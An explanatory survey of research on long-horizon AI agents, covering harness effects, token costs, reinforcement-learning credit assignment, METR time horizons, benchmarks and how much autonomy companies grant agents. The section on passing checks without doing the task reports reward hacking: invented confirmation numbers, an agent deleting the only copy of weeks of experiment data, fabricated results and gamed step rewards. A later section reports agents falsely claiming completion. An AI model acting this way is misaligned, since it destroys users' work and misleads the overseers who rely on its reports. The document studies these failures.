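### Is it the model or the harness?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among similarly capable leading models. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of each other in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

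Leaderboard comparisons like this one don't show how much a score would change if the same agent ran again. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this by running seven models in three coding harnesses and repeating many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a typical rerun. Switching models changed 26%. No harness was best for all seven models.

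Some pairings of harness and model did make a difference. On a larger set of 445 tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, probably because it doesn't continue a response that the length limit has cut off. On the 45 hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than the simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent. The same tools can also help one model and hinder another. When Fan and colleagues removed the specialised file tools and left only a command line, Nemotron-3 550B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.8% to 69.4%, but Mistral-Medium-3.5's fell from 68.6% to 45.4%.

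In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR found no clear benefit from using commercial harnesses instead of its own default ones. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with OpenAI's Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Two studies directly estimate how much the model and the harness each contribute to differences in performance. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in average scores, the harness for 12%, the match between model and harness for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* analyses individual successes and failures instead of averages, so the difficulty of the task matters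 more than the model or harness. The task explained 32% of the variance, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

These shares depend on which models and harnesses a study includes. Adding a very weak model would raise the model's share, and adding a badly configured harness would raise the harness's share. Liu and Han cite a case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim to leading models of similar ability, so the medical study doesn't refute it.

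The results are consistent if a harness has to meet certain basic needs and features beyond those add little. A strong model fails when its context window overflows, but most runs don't overflow a large window. The commercial harnesses meet most of these needs, which would explain why switching between them usually changes little.

### Tokens and time

Harnesses differ much more in cost than in success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a 40-fold difference in token costs between harnesses, but a difference of at most 8 points in success. One reason costs can grow so large is that every step sends the history again. If the fixed instructions take P tokens and each step adds h tokens, then n steps without compression send this many input tokens:

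nP + hn(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a harness with short instructions can still use many tokens. Liu and Han found that Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at each step, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code took 104 steps and mini-SWE-agent took 141. If each step added 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), the total would be about 7.1 million tokens for Claude Code and 10.0 million for mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent also used the most tokens in the actual runs.

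Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the cost of resending it. Even so, GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. For Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per attempt differed by less than 10% between the cheapest and most expensive harnesses.

A faster model would shorten only part of an agent's job. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, testing, building and checking code took 30% to 58% of the elapsed time for two of the models. If these steps took half the time, even an infinitely fast model would only halve the total. Failed runs also produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as successful ones, so much of the money spent on an agent can go to runs that fail.

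### Training on whole runs

A harness does not change the model itself. Developers can use reinforcement learning to make the model better at long tasks. The model attempts tasks inside a harness, and training makes the actions from successful runs more likely.

The probability of a run is the product of the model's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The environment's part doesn't depend on the model's parameters θ, so it drops out of the gradient, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the probability fastest:

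∇ log P(run) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | cₜ)

Developers therefore don't need to know how the airline's website works. A *policy-gradient* method multiplies this sum by the run's *advantage* A, a measure of how much better the run was than expected. The update makes the run's actions more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as fast becoming the standard for training agents, estimates the advantage by comparing several runs of the same task. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the formula, where Rᵢ is the reward of run i:

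Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the agent attempts the rebooking four times, and the reward is 1 if the passenger gets a suitable ticket within her budget.

| Run | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suitable ticket for €260 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Ticket for the wrong date | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Old ticket cancelled, no seat left | 0 | −0.58 |
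| 4 | Step limit reached | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so run 1 gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73. Training makes the actions in run 1 more likely and those in the other runs less likely. GRPO also limits how much each update can benefit from changing an action's probability, so that a few lucky runs don't change the model too much.

If all four runs fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. With a 1% chance of success per run, all four fail in 96% of groups.

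### Which of a hundred actions mattered?

If run 1 took a hundred actions, all of them get an advantage of +1.73, including any pointless searches. A sensible search in run 3 gets −0.58 because the agent later cancelled the ticket too early. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment".

Over many runs, useful actions occur more often in successful runs than in failed ones, so the errors average out, but slowly. Suppose one action raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 800 runs with the action and 800 without it.

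Rewarding intermediate steps can speed this up. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this on a video-editing agent. Training with GRPO on final results alone raised the agent's overall score from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding a fixed-weight reward for each step gave lower scores on three of the four task types, as the agent learned to collect step rewards while completing fewer tasks. Gradually reducing the weight of the step rewards gave the best overall score, 0.447.

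*ProCredit* (2026) isolates the effect of dividing credit within a run during training. It compares two methods that gave each run the same total score, only one of which also credited each turn separately based on progress. On the standard test set, that method's task completion rate was 6.1 percentage points higher with a 4-billion-parameter model, 3.4 points higher with a 9-billion-parameter model and 2.2 points higher with a 35-billion-parameter model. On a harder test set, the gains were 5.1, 1.7 and 3.1 points, respectively.

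A method called GiGPO instead compares different actions taken in the same situation. If two runs reach the same list of flights, and one then holds a seat while the other cancels the old ticket, GiGPO can compare what followed. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this works only when situations recur across the sampled runs. Finer credit also helps only if it is accurate. In the ProCredit experiments, GiGPO used the same progress rewards but did worse than plain GRPO with the two larger models, apparently because of its default discount factor.

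A learned critic, like the one in DreamerV3, can estimate credit even when no situation recurs. An action's credit is the change in the critic's prediction of the final reward. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when the agent holds a seat, holding the seat gets a credit of +0.3. *CAPO* (2026) gives critic-based credit to each complete action, since a single tool call may contain dozens of tokens. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes the critic's credit as finer than GRPO's but approximate. The critic also takes up memory during training.

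Developers can estimate the chance of success from a situation without a critic by starting fresh runs there and counting how many succeed. For a task with a hundred actions, 16 runs from the starting point and 16 after each action would add up to 1,616 extra runs. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions* proposes a version that needs fewer runs, in which a judge selects a few situations to test.

### Starting with shorter tasks

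Developers can also make early success more common by training on short tasks first and then lengthening them. *h1* (2025) tested this with chains of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 35.1% on chains of two. Reinforcement learning on single problems raised this to 39.4%, and training that also included chains of two raised it to 56.2%. Extending the training to chains of five raised the score on chains of two to 58.5%.

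Lengthening the training tasks raised accuracy on chains of five problems from 3.6% to 9.8%. This is a large relative gain, but accuracy remained low. If the model had been equally accurate on every problem, its 58.5% accuracy on chains of two would imply about 26% on chains of five.

For agents that use tools, developers often increase the number of turns allowed during training rather than the length of the tasks. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports that starting with many turns often led to repetitive reasoning and unproductive actions, and eventually to a collapse in training. Its method starts with a low limit and raises it in stages. *Long-MDR* (2026) reports a similar problem with a research agent. Training with a fixed limit of 75 turns worked about as well at first as training with 25, but the agent's performance with the 75-turn limit then declined.

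Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Elastic Horizon* that success levelled off as they raised the limit on run length. They therefore based the limit on the 90th percentile of the lengths of successful runs. This gave the best success rates in their tests and saved up to 25% of the tokens in each training step.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Suppose the automatic check for rebooking looks only for a confirmation number in the agent's final message. If the agent in run 1 had invented a number, GRPO would still have given that run an advantage of +1.73, making the agent more likely to invent numbers again. Looking up the number in the airline's system would catch the fake, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had also cancelled the passenger's return flight.

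Agents find such shortcuts without being trained on that particular check. Liu and Han found that in early runs with internet access, 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution from GitHub. They discarded those runs and blocked the agents' access to everything except the model. The shortcut made the benchmark a poor test of repair skill, but it wasn't necessarily bad behaviour, since a working programmer would be right to look for an existing fix.

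Other shortcuts cause serious damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a program and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run, but the run still passed the check. In another run that passed, the agent made up a result instead of computing it.

Step rewards give an agent more errors to exploit during training, because a learned reward can be wrong just as a world model can. *My FAULT* (2026) cites work in which further training against such a reward lowered the true success rate. It also notes that DeepSeek avoided learned step rewards for its R1 model partly for this reason.

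The same errors can affect evaluation. *The Horizon Gap* warns that the step-level measures used in training and in evaluation may share assumptions about what counts as progress. If both counted every completed form as progress, an agent that filled in useless forms would score better on both. To detect this, the developer needs a check that doesn't rely on those assumptions, such as asking a sample of passengers whether they got to Oslo.

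## How long and how complex are the tasks that current systems complete?

An agent that passes a check without doing the task also distorts measurements of what agents can do. METR's reviewers look for such runs before they calculate a time horizon, which expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to do it.

### From human timing to a fitted curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe METR's method, which has four stages.

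1. *Tasks.* The first suite contained 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, at three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster.
2. *Human times.* Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as one hour long.
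3. *Runs.* The model attempts each task about eight times (six in the current version), and software scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. *Fit.* METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

p(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%.

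The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two values imply a β of about 0.58, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by a third.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
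| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

According to this curve, the model fails about 9% of five-minute tasks but completes more than 20% of week-long (40-hour) ones. Both ends of the table are uncertain, because Kwa and colleagues say they had too little data to measure time horizons at success rates such as 95%, and the suite contained no 40-hour tasks.

The human times also need careful interpretation because only successful attempts count towards a task's length. On the two harder sets of tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so a "one-hour task" may be one that many professionals failed.

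Familiarity with the work also changes how long it takes. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on problems from METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

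### Is 50% success a coin toss?

A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of success on two-hour tasks on average, but its chance varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was originally measured at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

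Other models show the same consistency. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the model either solved the task every time or failed every time. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent, with success rates that depended only on the model and the task's length and overall difficulty. Rerunning an agent after it fails therefore often doesn't help. But if a company knows that an agent can do a particular task, it can expect a success rate well above 50% on that task.

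Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a single run succeeds half the time, becomes about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when four runs must all succeed.

Raising the required success rate shortens the time horizon. In the original measurements, the 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one, and for Claude Opus 4.5 it was about eleven times shorter. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the emphasis on 50%, arguing that reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. He is right that a company can't use the 50% time horizon to decide whether to leave an agent unsupervised. But the 80% time horizon has grown just as fast. Kwa and colleagues found that from 2019 to early 2025, it doubled every 204 days and the 50% one every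 207 days.

### Running out of long tasks

The table shows how quickly the estimates grew, and how uncertain they became.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

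The first four time horizons are rounded figures from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs both tasks the model usually solves and tasks it usually fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Running each of those five tasks six times would add little information, because runs of the same task usually agree. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The human times are also less certain for long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR has to estimate these times more often than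 it can measure them.

METR's task suite can still measure improvement at the 80% success level. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of about four hours. Naam estimates time horizons of only minutes for real work inside AI companies.

Changing the tasks can change the measured trend as well as individual scores. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of that change may come from the tasks rather than the models.

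METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On the new suite, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from The Information. If a working week means 40 hours, progress in 2026 was faster than Cotra expected in January, when her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours and she gave a 20% chance of more than about 40.

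The same update included tasks that need judgement, on which the models did much worse. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. A time horizon of a working week on tasks with checkable answers therefore doesn't apply to tasks in general.

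### Three hours at a terminal

A time horizon is based on whether an agent finished each task, so it doesn't show how far the agent got when it failed. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also measured partial progress. It tested 15 models on 77 tasks in a text terminal, with three hours per task. That limit applies to the agent's running time, so it isn't comparable with METR's hours, which measure how long tasks take humans.

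Each task has a score from 0 to 1, and the main threshold for solving it is 0.95. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 tasks (48%), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32, and Kimi K3 came third with 17. If only a perfect score counts, Astra completed 43%. Across all models, 192 of 1,145 runs (17%) reached 0.95. Each model has only one scored run per task, so Astra's lead over Sol may be partly luck, and the results don't measure how often a model would succeed if it repeated a task.

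Partial scores were much higher than completion rates. On tasks called *reconstructions*, an agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program does and has to write one that behaves the same way in new cases. The models averaged 0.65 with partial credit, but only 0.22 when the program had to pass as a whole. Li and colleagues argue that scoring only the outcome ignores hours of useful progress. That is a good reason to use partial scores when studying or training agents. But a program that mostly works may be worth very little to a customer, especially if finding the remaining fault is the hardest part.

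Astra's overall lead over Sol comes entirely from the reconstruction tasks. Astra solved 24 of the 30 reconstructions, compared with 18 for Sol, but only 13 of the 47 workflow tasks, compared with 14 for Sol. The task totals here are those used in the paper's results, which match its own count by task type. Another passage lists 46 workflow tasks and 31 reconstructions. The extra workflow task in the results is a new optimisation problem.

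More time would probably help some models much more than others. The models found 42% of all solutions after the first hour. But in the count based on half-hourly checks, Astra found 34 of its 36 solutions within an hour, and its average score on the workflow tasks rose only from 0.53 to 0.56 in the next two hours. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 took a median of 121 minutes to solve a task, largely because each of its steps took more than two minutes, so its results under the time limit reflect its speed as well as its ability.

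Long runs also get more expensive as the history grows. At list prices, without discounts for repeated text, the third hour accounted for 51% of spending but 21% of the solutions. Astra cost $838 per solved task and hy4 cost $19, although hy4 solved fewer than half as many tasks.

### Screens and itineraries

Terminal tasks suit language models because both the commands and the results are text. OSWorld 2.0 instead tests whether agents can operate a computer through its screen. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The times come from a simulation of how long each step takes.

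Scores on travel planning have been much lower. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a simulation of six cities built from real map data. An agent can look up places, routes, traffic, weather and opening hours, and has at most 200 steps per task. One "long-horizon" task is to plan three days in Shanghai around fixed arrival and hotel times, public transport and a daily budget. The best two models, both versions of Gemini, solved 8.7% of the long-horizon tasks, and the average was 3.4%.

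Part of the reason is that a single conflict can spoil an itinerary. An agent that meets each of 25 independent conditions 90% of the time will meet them all in only 7% of its plans. The scoring may also require an agent to show that it looked up the facts behind a decision, so a workable plan based on a guess can fail.

In these tasks, the simulated city stays the same while the agent works. Zhou and colleagues also made 149 matched pairs of tasks, in which the second version starts with the same request but adds an event such as a restaurant closing. The average success rate fell from 19.1% on the first version to 5.7% on the second, and to 4.0% when unrelated events were also happening.

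### Open-ended research

In research, an agent may have to decide what is worth trying. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 per run for computing and other operating costs. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation.

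METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. It then calculated the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget, which ranged from zero to $3,300 depending on the model. The human cost is very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates. Still, it is plausible that agents find some cheap improvements quickly, then gain less from additional money than people do.

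According to The Decoder, the speedrun's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle become part of the project, but many weren't very original. He praised one clever low-level optimisation from GPT-5.5, however.

The differences between these tests make their percentages a poor basis for ranking one kind of task against another.

| Test | What counts | Feedback during a run | Repeated attempts |
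|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | Reaching a fixed score | Results of the agent's own commands | Six or more runs per task, often unanimous |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | A score of at least 0.95, plus partial credit | Command results, and the run resumes if the agent wrongly claims to be done | One scored run per task |
| LiveGeo | Meeting all the applicable requirements | Replies from maps and other tools | Three runs per task, with the same events each time |
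| NanoGPT speedrun | A verified reduction in training time | Measured but noisy training times | Experiments continue until the budget runs out |

The scores of 48% on the terminal tasks and 8.7% on the itineraries don't measure how much harder the itineraries are, because the two sets of tasks had different rules for success, and the terminal agents could work for three hours and find out that they weren't finished.

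### Why is length a poor measure of complexity?

An agent that solves 1,000 unrelated one-hour mathematics problems has done 1,000 hours of human work, but METR's tracker counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A thousand people could share the work, and a mistake in one problem wouldn't affect the next. In a long debugging job, each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Such a job can be harder than the mathematics even if it takes only a day.

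The number of stages is no better as a measure of difficulty. In the terminal benchmark, the models averaged at least 0.5 on a legal task with 70 stages and about 600 documents, but below 0.5 on a 19-stage task about the purchase of the gym company Planet Fitness. Scores for partial progress may favour long tasks with many easy stages, but these results still don't fit a simple rule that more stages make a task harder.

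The time a task takes a person also may not match how hard it is for a model, because people and models find different things hard. A model can read 600 documents in minutes, which would take a person days. A person can often see at a glance that a scanned table has lost a column, but repairing a program that reads such tables is one of the terminal tasks on which the models averaged below 0.5.

Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. These tasks may also differ in length, which could explain part of the gap.

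Kwa and colleagues tried to separate length from other sources of difficulty by rating the longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messier", such as limited resources, novelty and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, so a time horizon measured on tidy tasks will overstate the length of messy tasks that models can complete. Performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

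### What accounts for the remaining failures?

The clearest evidence concerns changes that an agent has to notice for itself. In another experiment with three models, Zhou and colleagues varied how much the agents learned about events in the simulated city.

| What the agent faces | Average success |
|---|---|
| No changes | 21.9% |
| Relevant changes, all reported to the agent | 16.3% |
| Relevant changes that it has to discover | 7.2% |
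| Relevant changes among unrelated ones | 5.4% |

Having to discover the changes lowered scores by 9.1 percentage points, more than the other two steps combined. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different tasks, because the original requests were the same and only the events and the information about them varied.

The agents' query records help explain the drop. Across all nine models, agents made between 72% and 95% of their queries in the first third of the simulated time. After a relevant event, agents checked the place or condition it affected in only about 21% of runs. The rebooking agent would make the same mistake if it confirmed at six o'clock that the airport train was running and never checked again.

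Making more queries didn't solve the problem by itself. Models that made more of their queries late in the task tended to succeed more often, but a correlation across nine models is only suggestive. Among runs that observed every relevant event, 43% reached a correct decision, and 36% reported the events correctly but still decided wrongly.

Agents also fail because they often can't tell whether their work is correct. In the terminal benchmark, 92% of claims to have finished came from runs that never passed. Astra typically made its first claim after seven minutes and averaged 24 claims per failed run. Agents may have learned that an early claim isn't penalized, since the harness checks it and lets them continue, whereas an agent working for a customer would have stopped at its first claim.

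Tasks that give the agent examples to test against seem easier to complete. In a reconstruction, the agent can compare its program's output with six known cases, and only 4 of the 30 reconstructions were not completed by any model. In an audit-and-repair task, the agent has to find out what is wrong with an existing analysis before fixing it, and 12 of the 23 tasks were not completed by any model. The two groups also differ in subject, method of construction and other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to feedback. But the gap is consistent with the earlier finding that agents recover more often from mistakes that a failing test exposes.

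Irreversible actions also cause failures, though less often in these tests. Li and colleagues found 65 runs that ended with a clearly lower score than they had at an earlier checkpoint. Most of these losses were in games and puzzles, where a bad move can ruin a good position. Such losses may be rarer in the other terminal tasks because an agent working on files can often restore an earlier version.

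Agents have become less prone to repeating unsuccessful actions. Kwa and colleagues found that this caused 12 of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1, a model from 2024. Giving up or submitting work too early caused 16 of the o1 failures, compared with 8 of the GPT-4 failures. The comparison is rough because the o1 failures were on harder tasks, but the false claims of completion in the terminal benchmark also suggest that stopping at the right time remains difficult.

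Judgement is harder to separate from how researchers measure it. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when software can check the answer. The tasks that are easiest to score automatically are therefore also among the easiest to train on. New evaluations and research results have no such check. Models may be weak at producing them because they have had less useful training, because the work is inherently harder, or both. Giving models more expert feedback on research ideas, while keeping the problems equally difficult, could help distinguish these explanations.

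## How much multi-step work do deployed systems do?

An agent can work for hours unsupervised in a benchmark, but when a company uses one, somebody usually checks its work after a few steps. How much an agent does alone at a company depends on what the company permits as well as on what the agent can do.

### Agents inside companies

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked developers how their agents work. Between April and November 2025, they collected 306 survey responses and interviewed the teams behind 20 agents. Their main analysis uses the 86 responses that described systems in production or a pilot phase.

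Sixty of these developers reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes. For 68% it was at most ten, and for 47% it was fewer than five. Stopping this often limits how far a mistake can spread before someone has a chance to notice it. The whole job can still be longer, since an agent that stops after every ten steps can finish a job of a hundred.

In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers had fixed the order of the main tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurance approval for a treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to complete each part. An agent like this can take many steps and still do little long-range planning, because people have already done most of it. Only one of the 20 agents explores freely, and it works in an isolated environment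 with strict automated checks. The teams said they accepted less capable agents in return for more control.

The percentages are a weak guide to agents in general. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional network and advertised the survey at Berkeley events and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Even with a random sample of 60, the 68% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Each system also counts once, however many people use it. The models were those of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The interviews are more useful as evidence of why teams restrict their agents.

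### How long does Claude Code run by itself?

Usage records show what people do with an agent without relying on what developers report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code. A *turn* begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months.

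The longest turns did get longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the fall was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not its only cause.

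METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same period, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. METR's hours are human working time, while the length of a turn is the model's running time, so the ratio between them, less than a sixth, doesn't show how much of the model's ability people use. If an agent takes 20 minutes to rewrite a program that would take a programmer five hours, Anthropic would record a 20-minute turn. If the same model generated text 2.5 times as fast, and nothing else took any time, the turn would last eight minutes for the same work.

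METR's figure also comes with a success rate. A long turn counts towards Anthropic's figure even if the agent spent it going in circles.

Anthropic acknowledges these differences but still argues that people give models less independence than they could handle. Short turns are poor evidence for this, because many may be small requests that needed only 45 seconds. Data from Anthropic's own staff are more relevant. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Giving the agent more freedom evidently didn't prevent better results. But the models and the product were also improving, so the data don't show what would have happened if the staff had intervened less from the start.

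People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without their approval of each action in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to stop checking every action beforehand and watch for signs of trouble instead.

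### Who makes the decisions?

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, so it might contain about forty actions. Some prompts led to more than a hundred.

People made about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic defines these terms slightly differently from Sinha and colleagues. It counts choosing the goal, approach and stopping point as planning, and choosing which files to change and which commands to run as execution. But an agent that runs a test first to find out what to edit is ordering its steps by their expected consequences. Claude therefore probably did more short-range planning than its 30% share of planning decisions suggests,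 while people mostly decided the purpose of the work.

Each prompt led to more actions when users knew their subject, with about five in sessions that the study rated as novice and 12 in expert sessions. Novice sessions reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. These rates are low partly because successful work often leaves no such evidence. Novice sessions reached at least partial success 77% of the time, and the others did so 91% to 92% of the time.

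Claude judged the users' expertise and the outcomes by reading transcripts. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly may have made the user look less expert. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of activity and are probably where agents work longest alone.

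### When is it worth skipping a check?

Every stop for approval takes somebody's time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model when a firm should let AI carry out several steps in a row, which they call an *AI chain*, before a person looks at the result.

Suppose a person needs t minutes to instruct the AI and check the final output, and the AI completes step i with probability qᵢ. If any step fails, the person tries the whole chain again. When failures are independent, the expected human time is:

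t/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

In a hypothetical example, a travel agency claiming compensation for a delayed passenger has to find the flight records, look up the rules, decide whether the airline was at fault, and write the claim. Each step takes an employee ten minutes without AI. Instructing the AI and checking its output takes two minutes, whether the AI does one step or all four. The table compares a case in which the AI succeeds at each step 95% of the time with one in which it judges fault correctly only 10% of the time.

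| Arrangement | Minutes if every step is easy | Minutes if judging fault is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Employee does everything | 40 | 40 |
| AI does each step, with four separate checks | 8.4 | 26.3 |
| AI does all four steps, with one check | 2.5 | 23.3 |
| AI does the first two, employee judges fault, AI writes the claim | 14.3 | 14.3 |

When all four steps are easy, having the AI do them in one chain requires one check instead of four and saves about six minutes. When judging fault is hard, the four-step chain fails so often that the employee should do that step herself. The AI then does the two steps before it as one chain and the step after it separately, with a check for each. If the hard step came last, the AI could do the other three in one chain, and the total time would fall to 12.3 minutes.

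A chain can also make it sensible to give the AI a step that a person does faster. Suppose every step is easy for the AI, but the employee can judge fault in one minute. Using the AI for that step alone would take 2.1 minutes, so the employee should do it by hand if it is the only step. But stopping the chain for the employee to do it would bring the total to 5.3 minutes, compared with 2.5 for letting the AI do everything.

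Improvements in the AI may therefore have no effect at first and then a large one. In the difficult version of the example, raising the AI's success at judging fault from 1% to 15% saves no time, because the employee still does that step. Raising it from 15% to 50% makes it worthwhile to have the AI do the full chain, which cuts the total time from 14.3 minutes to 4.7.

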